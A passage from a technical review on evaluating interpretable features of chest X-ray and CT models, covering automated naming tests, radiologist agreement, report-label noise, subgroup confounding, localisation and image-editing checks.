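|---|---|
| Surgical clips | 0.96 |
| An image marker in double brackets | 0.91 |
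| Atelectasis | 0.88 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.86 |
| Someone reported the findings by telephone at once | 0.86 |
| The words "possible" or "possibly" | 0.86 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.84 |
| Enlarged heart, often with changes in the lung vessels | 0.43 |
| Comparison with earlier studies | 0.40 |

Features for reporting style scored as high as features for disease. This makes sense because the score measures only whether a description predicts activity, and a mention of a telephone call is easy to spot in a report. The two descriptions of an enlarged heart sound equally clinical, so a doctor who saw only the descriptions could not tell which one predicted its feature well and which did no better than guessing.

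The description about double brackets is wrong, and the test did not detect the error. The researchers had put double brackets around the current position so that GPT-4o could find it, and had replaced each image with a placeholder. MAIRA-2 processed neither the brackets nor the placeholder. The feature is evidently active at the end of an image, but its name doesn't indicate what in the image activates it, if anything does.

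Bouzid and colleagues found seven apparent repetitions among the 61 features whose descriptions scored above 0.85, including two features for atelectasis and two for a raised half of the diaphragm. The autoencoder may have split one concept into several features, or the features may differ in a way that the descriptions miss.

GPT-4o worked from text alone because the researchers doubted that general models could read chest X-rays reliably. A high score for "pleural effusion" therefore shows that the feature is active where the text concerns effusions, but not that it responds to fluid on the radiograph. The researchers also tried adding the radiologist's findings to each sample as a description of the image, but this did not increase the number of features with good names.

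Bouzid and colleagues think their method may have missed some interpretable features. A naming model that could read radiographs might recognise features that depend on the image. Inactive samples that more closely resemble the active ones could lead to more exact descriptions. Some features may be easier to describe by their effect on the report than by the samples that activate them (a later section covers the attempts to steer MAIRA-2 this way). The researchers also found they had reversed the order of the nested groups in the autoencoder, which seems to have made the features slightly less interpretable.

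The count of 288 could also be too high. The active samples in the scoring test came from the top fifth of each feature's activations, so the test did not show whether the names fit weaker activations.

### Naming features from the images in MedSAE

Renzulli and colleagues gave the radiographs to the naming model, MedGemma, a four-billion-parameter medical model that takes both images and text. For each MedSAE feature, they used it to describe what 30 CheXpert images had in common. Fifteen were the images that activated the feature most, and the other 15 came from around the middle of its activation range. They then used the same model to judge 30 active and 30 inactive images, chosen at random.

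The researchers list 21 descriptions with an accuracy of at least 0.70. The table gives some of them.

| Description, paraphrased | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Severe pulmonary oedema with trapped air and air under the skin | 0.82 |
| Consolidation in the right upper lobe, possibly with a cavity | 0.77 |
| Right-sided effusion, possibly in separate pockets | 0.75 |
| Severe right-sided pneumothorax with air under the skin and several lines or tubes | 0.73 |
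| Pulmonary oedema with an enlarged heart | 0.73 |
| Heart device with pulmonary oedema | 0.72 |
| Normal chest X-ray of an upright patient | 0.72 |
| Enlarged heart with pulmonary oedema | 0.70 |

Most of these names combine several findings. The judge gives one answer for the whole description, so the score doesn't show which part predicts the feature. For example, the "pneumothorax" feature might respond to the escaped air, the air under the skin or the tubes. The best description oddly combines fluid in the lungs with air in the wrong places, and may simply fit very sick patients.

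With only 60 test images per feature, a few names could reach 0.70 by luck. A judge that guessed would have a probability of about 0.0013 of getting at least 42 of 60 right. About 5,700 of the 8,192 features were ever active, so guessing alone should produce seven or eight scores of 0.70 or more, most of them 0.70 or 0.72. Luck is not a plausible explanation for the 0.82. Renzulli and colleagues also found fewer high scores when they shuffled the names among the features, so the names as a group carry some information.

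Of the autoencoder's 5,700 features, 21 passed 70%, compared with two of the 512 numbers in the original embedding. Both shares are about 0.4%, so on this measure the autoencoder mainly produced more candidates. Its share may be somewhat higher, because the list of 21 leaves out duplicate descriptions.

Tang and colleagues proposed a stricter test for CXR-LanIC. They would keep a feature only if a model's checks on new examples agreed with the feature's description at least 80% of the time. Only one of the features listed for MedSAE would meet that threshold.

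### How well the judge reads radiographs

A low score can result from the judge's errors. If a feature tracked effusions perfectly but the judge recognised them correctly only 70% of the time, the accuracy would be 0.70.

MedGemma does not read radiographs well. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of the same size on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. It answered 58.2% correctly, while always answering "no" would have scored 52.0%. When they swapped the radiograph for one with the opposite label, MedGemma gave the same answer to nearly half of the questions it had originally answered correctly. On a separate set of 200 cases, the systems they tested scored between 50% and 73%, compared with 82% and 86% for two radiologists.

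A judge may also fail to detect one finding. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two models that answered "no" for all 432 radiographs with a pneumothorax. If either model were the judge, a perfect pneumothorax feature would get an F1 of zero. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should first measure how well it recognises each finding on radiographs that radiologists have labelled.

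Errors can also raise scores, particularly when the same model names a factor and judges the name. If MedGemma mistakes raised diaphragms for effusions, it will name a factor that tracks raised diaphragms "pleural effusion" and then mark new images of raised diaphragms as effusions. The wrong name will therefore get a high score. A different judge model would help only if it did not make the same mistake.

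### Checking names against each patient's report

To avoid relying on a model's reading of images, the judge can check the names against a radiologist's report. Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026) did this for abdominal CT scans in *MedConcept*, using features from Merlin, a model that represents images and text in a shared space.

The features' names came from a vocabulary of medical terms rather than from examples. The vocabulary was compiled from a public database and expanded with ChatGPT, and Merlin turned each term into a vector. Each feature got the term whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the feature's direction. This method requires few resources, but it gives every feature a name, even if the closest term is a poor match. Any errors in how Merlin relates images to text also affect the names.

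For each scan, MedGemma then compared the names of the most active features with the patient's report. It marked a name as "aligned" if the report supported it, "unaligned" if the report contradicted it or gave it no support, and "uncertain" if the report was too vague to decide. The scan's aligned score was the fraction of names the report supported, so 8 of 25 would give 0.32.

| Collection | Median aligned score, top 25 names |
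|---|---|
| MerlinPlus | about 0.30–0.35 |
| AbdomenAtlas 3.0 | below 0.1 |

The reports supported about a third of the names in one collection and fewer than a tenth in the other, where the median unaligned score was above 0.8. Haque and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how much detail the reports contain. A finding that is visible on the scan but missing from the report counts as unaligned, so the true agreement may be higher. The names may also be worse for the second collection, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

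The aligned names may not all be informative either. In the best cases, they included terms for blood vessels and for the membranes that hold the bowel in place, which could fit many abdominal scans. Haque and colleagues do not report how often a name would align with another patient's report, which would show how much of the agreement depends on the individual patient.

### Controls with random weights

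A naming method should give worse results when the model has learned nothing. Wesp and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on CT and MRI embeddings from two trained image models, BiomedParse and DINOv3, and, as a control, from a copy of BiomedParse with random weights.

Some of the autoencoders reconstructed the untrained model's embeddings well, but their features classified anatomy poorly, with an AUROC of 0.606 to 0.651. For the trained models, the best sparse features kept at least 90% of the original embeddings' performance.

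The researchers also scored how consistently the ten images that most strongly activated a feature showed the same organs. The untrained model scored 0.038 to 0.202, compared with 0.356 to 0.714 for DINOv3. BiomedParse ranged from 0.036 to 0.394, so with some settings its features were no more consistent than the untrained model's.

To test names, Wesp and colleagues chose the 100 features with the highest consistency scores for each trained model. A larger version of MedGemma described each feature from five images and information about the scan and the patient. A separate run of the same model then received the same five images and ranked five descriptions, one of which was correct. It ranked the correct description first for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features, compared with the 20 expected from guessing.

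This is a much easier test than detection. The judge saw the images the description was based on, so the test did not check whether the name applied to new images. The wrong descriptions came from other features chosen at random, and it takes little skill to tell an abdominal CT from an MRI of another region. The features were also among the best of several thousand. The dataset contained no pathological cases, so the names describe things such as organs, the type of scan and the patient's age, not disease. No medical expert reviewed them.

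The researchers did not run the naming test on the untrained model because they considered its features meaningless. The test would have been worth running, because studies of language models suggest that the untrained model might have done well. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that features from language models with random weights often got naming scores similar to those from trained models. Many of the random models' features responded to a single word. Such features are easy to name because an untrained network still processes the same word consistently. *SAEBench* (2025) reports only slightly higher naming scores for a trained model than for a random one.

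Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model, keeping some of the autoencoder's weights at or near their random starting values during training. Its naming score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for an autoencoder trained normally.

The same could happen with chest X-rays. A pacemaker is a bright object with a distinctive shape, and an untrained network might respond to it consistently enough for a feature to detect it. The name "pacemaker" would then be correct, even though the network had learned nothing. A random-weights control therefore tests whether training produced the feature, not whether the name is right.

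### What a machine judge can establish

A machine judge can test whether a description predicts a feature's activity better than a random description would. Because it can do this for thousands of features, it is useful for rejecting bad names before a radiologist spends time on them. If the test includes a shuffled control and the judge's error rate for each finding is known, a low score is a good reason to discard a name.

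Having doctors judge the names doesn't necessarily make the test better. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four experienced clinicians rated 30 machine-written names for features of intensive-care data. Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5, but they often disagreed about individual names, with a weighted kappa of 0.11 to 0.47 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Some of the names they objected to specified a cause, such as shock due to heart failure, when the data could not distinguish it from other kinds of shock. A chest X-ray feature named "pneumonia" would have a similar fault if the images showed only consolidation.

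The clinicians saw the same examples as the naming model, so they could judge whether a name was reasonable for those examples. But a reasonable name can still be wrong about what activates the feature. Suppose a feature responds only to chest drains, and a naming model calls it "pneumothorax" because most of the patients with drains have a pneumothorax. Of 100 radiographs that activate the feature, 80 show a pneumothorax, compared with 5 of 100 that don't activate it. A radiologist who read every film correctly would mark 80 of the first group and 5 of the second, giving a precision of 80/85 = 0.94, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.86, as high as for the enlarged-heart feature in MAIRA-2.

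A more accurate judge would not fix this, because the judge in the example already makes no mistakes. The test needs different radiographs, including some that show a pneumothorax without a drain and some that show a drain without a pneumothorax. The feature would be inactive on the first kind and active on the second, so the name "pneumothorax" would be wrong for both.

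## Measuring agreement between factors and radiologists' findings

Researchers can avoid a machine judge's errors by using radiologists' readings of the same films as the reference standard against which they score a factor. But radiologists often disagree about what a film shows, so even a perfect factor would not get a perfect score.

### How far radiologists agree

The percentage of films on which two readers agree is misleading when a finding is rare, because readers who nearly always answer "no" will usually match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

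κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reader answers "yes". In *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting*, radiologists and clinicians agreed about lung cavities on 82% of 240 films, but kappa was only 0.31. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works when different films have different readers.

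In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had six radiologists read each of 1,100 films from five Indian hospitals. The six formed two panels of three, which first voted and then discussed their disagreements anonymously online. The table gives alpha between two single readers and between the two panels.

| Finding | Single readers | Panels, majority vote | Panels, after discussion |
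|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Pulmonary oedema, at least moderate | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Readers disagreed for different reasons depending on the finding. Some missed fractures, but usually agreed once a colleague had pointed one out. With opacities, they saw the same patch but disagreed about what to call it. With enlarged hearts and oedema, they used different thresholds for what counted as abnormal. A factor could therefore measure heart width exactly and still not match many readers' labels. The measured ratio of heart width to chest width would be a better reference for such a factor than a yes-or-no label.

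Radiologists' choice of words also depends on their experience. Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2022), in *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, asked six radiologists to label 100 films twice, at least three weeks apart. The two with more than ten years' experience used "infectious infiltrate" on 13 to 30 films, while the two novices used it on at most two and preferred "decreased translucency". Some readers labeled the same films differently the second time. The lowest self-agreement for infiltrates was 0.26 on a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one half, which means the reader gave the same answer both times on 63% of films.

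Agreement looks better in Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*. Three of seventeen chest radiologists read each film, and kappa was between 0.74 and 0.81 for most findings, but only 0.48 for airspace opacity. However, these values are inflated because all three readers of a film saw the same suggested labels, and because the researchers compared each reader with a majority that included that reader's own vote.

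A majority vote gives one label per film but doesn't show how close the vote was. Most of the five radiologists saw atelectasis in 153 of the 500 CheXpert test studies. All five saw it in only 32, according to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026).

A factor's score therefore needs to be compared with radiologists' scores. In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2018) compared nine radiologists with the majority vote of three chest specialists on 420 films from ChestX-ray14. The nine had an estimated AUROC of 0.94 for pneumothorax, 0.90 for effusion, 0.81 for atelectasis and 0.73 for infiltration. A factor with an AUROC of 0.75 would be as good as these radiologists at detecting infiltration but much worse at detecting pneumothorax.

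### What report labels do to a score

Labels from reports look more reliable than image readings because readers agree more about text than about images. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had two consultant radiologists label 650 films from Cambridge without seeing the reports, and label the reports without seeing the films. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the films. For four common findings, kappa between the two readers ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 on the reports, but from 0.15 (atelectasis) to 0.67 (effusion) on the films.

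Labels that readers agree on can still fail to match the image. When labeling reports, the two readers agreed most about consolidation (0.94), but consolidation had the lowest agreement between report and image labels (about 0.22). Across twelve findings, the report labels were negative for 59% of the positive image labels, and the image labels were negative for 40% of the positive report labels.

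Some of the mismatch comes from labelling rules. Jain and colleagues note that the radiologist who labelled the CheXpert reports had to mark only the most specific condition, so a report of oedema did not also count as lung opacity. The radiologists who labelled the images marked both. The programs that extract labels add errors too. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* gives a disagreement rate of 39.1% for cardiomegaly between two programs applied to MIMIC-CXR reports.

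Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check a sample of labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and each radiologist accepted fewer than 60% of the labels. But the radiologists also disagreed with each other on 47 images. In 40 of those cases, one accepted the label while the other saw no finding or could not make it out, so not every rejected label is a labelling error.

A factor's score can depend heavily on whether the labels come from the images or the reports. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, radiologists who looked at the images from 1,000 studies labeled 121 as showing an enlarged heart, while those who read the reports labeled 37. Only about 13 studies were in both groups. A factor that matched the image labels perfectly would have an F1 of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.62 against the report labels.

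There is a simple formula for this loss:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

PPV is the share of positive labels that are correct, and NPV is the share of negative labels that are correct. In the example they are 0.35 and 0.89, so the multiplier is 0.24, and a factor with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of 0.60. The formula assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the factor's value, both among films that show the finding and among films that do not. If radiologists mention very large hearts more often than slightly enlarged ones, the measured AUROC of a heart-size factor will fall by less than the formula implies.

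The reference standard can also change which model scores best. Fytas and colleagues ranked classifiers by AUROC, once against image labels and once against report labels. For effusion, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.96. For atelectasis, the correlation was only about 0.21 among image-text models fine-tuned on disease labels. The best-scoring factor for atelectasis could likewise depend on which labels are used.

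### Matching one factor to one finding

The simplest way to match factors with findings is to compute the AUROC of every factor for every finding, then pick the factor with the highest AUROC for each finding. Correlation works similarly and suits findings with a measured size. The sign doesn't matter for a variational autoencoder, since a factor that falls as fluid increases is as informative as one that rises.

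The whole table of scores is more useful than the highest score alone, because a factor with an AUROC of 0.85 for effusion and 0.84 for an enlarged heart may only reflect how ill the patient is.

Searching through many factors also produces good matches by luck. SAE-Rad has 49,152 features. If that many random factors were compared with a finding present in 10 of 1,000 films, the best would typically reach an AUROC of about 0.85. With 100 positive films, it would reach about 0.63. Researchers should therefore choose the match on one set of films and score it on another.

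### Matching several factors to one finding

One-to-one matching scores a sparse autoencoder too low when it has split a finding into several features. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, address this with Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, which builds a small group of features for each finding and treats each feature as either active or inactive.

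Suppose that 20 films show an effusion, 12 on the right and 8 on the left, and that an autoencoder has these three features:

| Feature | Active films with effusion | Active films without | F1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 12 right-sided | 1 | 0.73 |
| B | 11 of the same 12 | 0 | 0.71 |
| C | all 8 left-sided | 2 | 0.53 |

The two best features, A and B, do no better together than A alone, because B covers only films that A already covers. Matching pursuit also starts with A, but then removes the films that A covers from the target. Only the left-sided effusions remain, so it picks C next. The group of A and C counts as active when either feature is active, which gives 20 correct films, 3 false alarms and an F1 of 40/43 = 0.93. The procedure stops when adding another feature would not raise the F1, or when the group reaches a set size. Klotz and colleagues recommend a limit of three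 features and a selection rule that weights precision above recall.

The method was tested on photographs of birds with labelled attributes and of everyday scenes with labelled objects. The autoencoders had between 128 and 4,096 features. Larger autoencoders are more likely to match a label by chance, so the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size was subtracted from each trained autoencoder's score.

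A feature that matches an attribute well may still depend on something that merely accompanies it, so a perturbation check tested for this. An image-editing model changed one attribute of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and kept the bird, its pose and the background the same. The features matched to "spotted" should then switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. The score is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the second, so a perfect result is 2. For everyday scenes, the model only removed objects, so a perfect result is 1. Untrained autoencoders and random activations scored close to zero on both the bird images and the everyday scenes.

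Larger autoencoders often matched the labels better but had lower perturbation scores. With the Top-K design on bird images, the matching score rose until the autoencoder had 2,048 features, while the perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, the perturbation score eventually fell for three of the four designs, although matching kept improving or levelled off. The Matryoshka design held up better there as it grew, but its scores were lower overall. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized autoencoders.

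The same sizes may not be best for radiographs, which look much more alike than birds and street scenes do. The result is still a reason to run a perturbation check on an autoencoder with tens of thousands of features before trusting its matches. Matching pursuit is also limited for chest films because it ignores how strongly a feature is active. That strength matters little for identifying a pacemaker but a great deal for judging the width of a heart.

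### Agreement within subgroups

A factor can agree with radiologists overall without detecting the finding. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 films come from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to stand, and that these 400 include 90 of the 100 films that show effusions. Suppose also that a factor is 1 on every portable film and 0 on every upright one.

| Films | With effusion | Without effusion | AUROC of the factor |
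|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 90 | 310 | 0.50 |
| Upright | 10 | 590 | 0.50 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 0.78 |

AUROC compares each film that shows an effusion with each film that does not, which makes 90,000 pairs. In 90 × 590 = 53,100 of them, the effusion is on a portable film and the other film is upright, so the factor ranks them correctly. It ranks 10 × 310 = 3,100 pairs incorrectly. The other 33,800 pairs are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (53,100 + 16,900)/90,000 = 0.78.

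A factor that only tracks whether a film is portable or upright has the same value on every film within either group, so it cannot separate films with fluid from films without it. A factor that detected fluid would keep most of its AUROC within each group. Researchers should therefore report agreement separately for portable and upright films, and for the values of other variables related to the finding, such as hospital, sex and the presence of a device.

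The proportions in the example are realistic. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), 38% of the ChestX-ray14 test films, 84% of the CheXpert films and none of the films in a Vietnamese collection were taken from front to back, the usual direction for a portable machine. On the Vietnamese films, the factor in the example would never be active, and its AUROC would drop to 0.5.

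Subgroups need enough positive films. With only 10 effusions among the 600 upright films, a factor with continuous values that is unrelated to effusion could easily score anywhere from 0.32 to 0.68. Collecting more upright films with effusions is better than relying on these 10.

### Agreement about location

Another test is whether the factor responds to the part of the X-ray where radiologists see the finding. Most of the evidence concerns disease classifiers and saliency maps, which are heat maps of the areas that most influenced a model's output.

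*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard test, CheXlocalize. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on CheXpert films, and three others outlined them again as a human benchmark. The researchers scored heat maps by intersection over union, which is the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. They also measured the hit rate, which is the share of cases in which the hottest point of the map falls inside the radiologists' outline.

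Grad-CAM, which builds its map from a network's internal activations and their influence on the output, was generally the best of seven methods. Its overlap was 27% worse than the benchmark radiologists' on average, and its hit rate was 29% worse. It did worst on findings that were small, irregular or in several places. Its overlap was better than the benchmark radiologists' for atelectasis and consolidation, perhaps because the edges of these findings are hard to draw.

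The classifier detected support devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but the hottest point on its heat map was on a device in only 36% of cases. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the classifier relied on the wrong part of the image or the heat map misrepresented what it relied on.

Newer networks still do not consistently match radiologists. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* reports that Grad-CAM's hit rate on 520 CheXpert findings was 0.575 for a DenseNet, an older design, and 0.381 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. Drexel and colleagues report that RadPRISM matched radiologists on enlarged hearts, but its hit rate for an enlarged mediastinum was 0.657, compared with 0.957 for radiologists.

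Some heat maps mark the right place without using anything specific to the individual X-ray, because organs are in similar places in every patient. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, tested for this by drawing a box around the hot area of each map and comparing it with the same box moved to a random place, a shifted place or the centre of the image. Under a lenient scoring rule, a fixed box found every enlarged heart in ChestX-ray14. Two standard kinds of heat map beat the moved boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings in that dataset, and on two or three of eight to ten findings in CheXlocalize. Radiologists' own boxes beat the moved ones on four to seven of seven or eight findings, so the test can be passed.

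Overlap also does not show that a model used the region. Qiu built a map that combined a classifier's heat map with a measure of how much each patch differed from the same patch in other patients. On ChestX-ray14, it matched radiologists' boxes better than the standard maps did. But when Qiu covered parts of the X-ray and recorded how the classifier's score changed, this map was the worst at identifying which parts mattered.

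Researchers can apply the same tests to a factor by making the heat map for the factor's value instead of a disease score. They should compare the map with the outlines of several findings. CheXlocalize includes outlines of support devices as well as pneumothorax, so researchers could check whether a "pneumothorax" factor responds to the escaped air or to the chest tube. Rajpurkar and colleagues show an X-ray on which their classifier correctly detected a pneumothorax, but its heat map centred on the chest tube.

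### Designing a reader study

A good reader study chooses factors without regard to how good they look. If there are only a few dozen, radiologists can examine all of them. If there are thousands, researchers should draw a random sample. If radiologists can name 30 of 100 randomly chosen features, the share they could name among all the features is probably between about 21% and 40%. Hand-picked examples cannot provide such an estimate. Bouzid and colleagues scored nearly all of MAIRA-2's features, but they used a language model as the judge. RadPRISM's reader study covered all 19 concepts.

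The researchers should mix control factors in with the real ones, including random directions in the embedding and features from an untrained network, because people can find a pattern in almost any set of films. If readers name 60% of the real factors and 50% of the controls, the names are weak evidence that training produced meaningful factors. Klotz and colleagues used both kinds of control, though with labelled photographs instead of human readers. Wesp and colleagues had a random-weights control for medical scans but did not test names on it.

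At least three radiologists, working separately, should then name each factor after viewing films that span its whole range of values. They would not see a machine-written name, the disease labels or which factors are controls, and they could answer "no consistent finding". A second group of radiologists would check new films for the proposed finding without seeing the factor's values, so that the people who chose a name don't also decide whether it fits. These films should include unusual combinations, such as a chest drain without a pneumothorax.

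None of the chest X-ray studies of CLAP, SAE-Rad, MedSAE, CXR-LanIC or RadPRISM compared factors with radiologists' independent findings. The radiologist in the SAE-Rad study saw only finished reports, and the residents in the RadPRISM study could see RadPRISM's answers. In the CLEAR study, radiologists rated whether concepts were relevant to a disease, not whether they were visible on an X-ray.

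The study should report agreement for each finding and subgroup, next to the agreement between one radiologist and the panel. RadPRISM's study gives results for each concept, which revealed a weakness on fractures that an average would have concealed.

The last step is to count the findings that no factor covers. Researchers start from a list of clinically important findings and look for a factor, or a small group of factors, that matches each one on new films. They could count a finding as covered if the match agrees with the panel at least as well as a single radiologist does, on both portable and upright films. This standard would be too easy for nodules, because single readers barely agree on them, so a CT scan would be a better reference. None of the five chest X-ray studies includes such a count. Klotz and colleagues come closest, with bird and scene images, because they average the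 matching score over all the labelled attributes, so an attribute without a good match lowers the average.

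## Changing a factor to see what it controls

A factor that matches radiologists' readings in every subgroup of films contains information about the finding, but the model may not use that information. For example, a classifier could compute a number that tracks pacemakers perfectly and give it no weight in any of its scores.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines an attention head, a part of a network that selects which regions of an image to draw on. This head focused on annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. When the researchers painted over the annotations, its attention to the corners fell in 158 of 200 images. When they switched the head off in two diagnostic classifiers, predictions for annotated images were affected no more than those for normal ones.

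In an intervention, researchers change one part of a model, leave the rest alone and observe the effect. They don't need to do this for a linear classifier on sparse features, because w·d already gives each feature's effect on the score. In a deeper network, later layers can amplify or cancel a change, so researchers have to run the model to measure its effect.

A model may be using a factor even if removing it has no effect. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of language models, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour that the researchers knew it was tied to. They note that other features may carry the same information. A chest X-ray model with two features for atelectasis could likewise lose one and write the same report. A flaw in the test can also hide a factor's effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a study of small artificial models, the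 first version of the steering code always pushed features in the positive direction, so a feature that matched its target with the opposite sign had a measured effect of exactly zero.

After changing a factor, researchers can turn the edited factors back into an image, which helps to show what the factor represents. They can also let the model continue and check how its report or disease score changes, which shows how the model uses the factor.

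### SAE-Rad's edited radiographs

SAE-Rad cannot draw images, so Abdulaal and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model, which produces an image by gradually removing random noise. It learned to draw MIMIC-CXR radiographs from their Rad-DINO embeddings, at 128 × 128 pixels. To edit a radiograph, the researchers set one feature's activation to 15, rebuilt the embedding, and corrected for the part that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. In effect, the diffusion model receives

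v′ = v + (15 − f)d

where v is the original embedding, f is the feature's original activation and d is its direction. To remove the feature, they set its activation to 0 instead.

They had three criteria:

1. The edit produces the intended change.
2. Other features stay as they were.
3. The researchers can reverse the change by editing the same activation.

They illustrate the test with a pacemaker feature and an enlarged-heart feature. For each, they show one radiograph with the feature added and removed, and a map of the pixels that changed. They conclude that their descriptions accurately reflect what the features do.

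Some of this follows directly from the formula. The edit changes only one activation, so the others in the list stay fixed whatever the feature means. If the feature was already inactive, undoing the edit subtracts the same vector the researchers added, so even a random direction would pass the third test. The more important test is whether the picture changes only in the right place. Abdulaal and colleagues judged this by eye, in what they call "a qualitative experiment".

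Two examples are also very weak evidence about 49,152 features. The researchers chose both features after looking through the images that activated them most, and they chose the size of the edit by trial. Even if they had drawn the two features at random, two successes out of two would be compatible with a success rate as low as 16%. A pacemaker and an enlarged heart are also among the easiest findings to see at this resolution. The pictures show that a sparse feature can control a recognisable finding, but not how often this happens.

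### Edits along concept vectors

Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) ran a larger test of image editing in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, using directions they had found with disease labels. They started from an autoencoder trained only to rebuild chest X-rays. For each condition, they trained a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of 250 images with the label from those of 250 images without it. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Adding it to an embedding should exaggerate the condition in the rebuilt image, and subtracting it should reduce the condition.

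They first checked whether different datasets gave the same direction. For atelectasis, the averaged vectors from ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert had a cosine similarity of 0.41, while random vectors scored about zero. The two vectors therefore share a component, but a similarity of 0.41 is an angle of 66 degrees, so most of each vector is specific to its dataset. The shared component could include a shortcut common to both hospitals.

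Maksudov and colleagues then used intersection over union to measure how much the changed pixels overlapped with boxes around the finding. They compared their method with Latent Shift, from *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021), which moves the embedding in the direction that most changes a disease classifier's score.

| Finding | Concept vector from ChestX-ray14 | Latent Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.363 | 0.286 |
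| Mass | 0.064 | 0.141 |
| Effusion | 0.050 | 0.143 |
| Atelectasis | 0.039 | 0.096 |
| Nodule | 0.0004 | 0.009 |

The concept vector did better than Latent Shift only for cardiomegaly, and the equivalent vector from CheXpert scored 0.22, below Latent Shift. As with heat maps, good overlap with the heart is weak evidence because the heart's position hardly varies. For small findings, the edit often did not change the image meaningfully. Maksudov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder cannot reproduce such fine detail, and that one vector cannot represent a finding that appears in different parts of the lung. If the first explanation is correct, the vector may be right even though the edited image does not show the finding.

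The overlap score also does not cover SAE-Rad's second criterion. A vector for effusion could change the fluid and slightly enlarge the heart, and the score would not show which other finding had changed.

### Changes that the image generator adds

When an edited radiograph shows an unwanted change, either the factor or the image generator may be responsible. Suppose a factor represents only pacemakers. Patients with pacemakers often have enlarged hearts, so a generator trained on hospital films may draw a larger heart whenever the embedding indicates a pacemaker. The factor would then appear to represent both findings. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, note that image generators tend to learn broad statistical associations of this kind, which makes isolated edits difficult.

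Some generators exaggerate the problem. Many diffusion models use guidance, a setting that makes the requested attributes show more clearly. It favours images in proportion to

p(x) × p(c | x)^ω

where x is the image, c is the full list of requested attributes and ω is the strength of the guidance. Suppose that the request includes "female", and that two otherwise equal images look female with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Without extra guidance (ω = 1), the first is favoured by a factor of 1.5. With ω = 3, the factor is 1.5³, or about 3.4. The generator therefore exaggerates the patient's sex even if the researcher only wanted to add an effusion.

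*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that editing a finding in MIMIC-CXR images also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex, a problem it calls attribute amplification. The proposed method gives each group of attributes its own guidance weight, ω, so the generator can strengthen the edited attribute and leave the others alone. This reduced the unwanted changes, but the method needs a list of attributes to protect, so an edit could still alter something nobody has labelled, such as a chest drain.

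Xing and colleagues show one way to measure such side effects, using separate classifiers to check whether an edit changed the intended attribute and preserved the others. When they used four generators to change the direction of the X-ray beam, the new direction was right in 96–100% of images. The classifier for effusion still gave the original answer in only 71–76%, and the classifier for sex in 73–95%. Some of these failures are probably the classifiers' own mistakes, so a study should also run the same classifiers on unedited films. Xing and colleagues also ask for a null edit, in which the request changes nothing and the generator should return the same image.

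Another useful control for a learned factor is to move the embedding the same distance in random directions. If random edits enlarge the heart as often as editing the pacemaker feature does, the enlargement is little evidence about that feature. In their perturbation check, Klotz and colleagues instead edited the image and observed the feature, but this also depends on an image generator that changes only one thing.

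### Steering MAIRA-2

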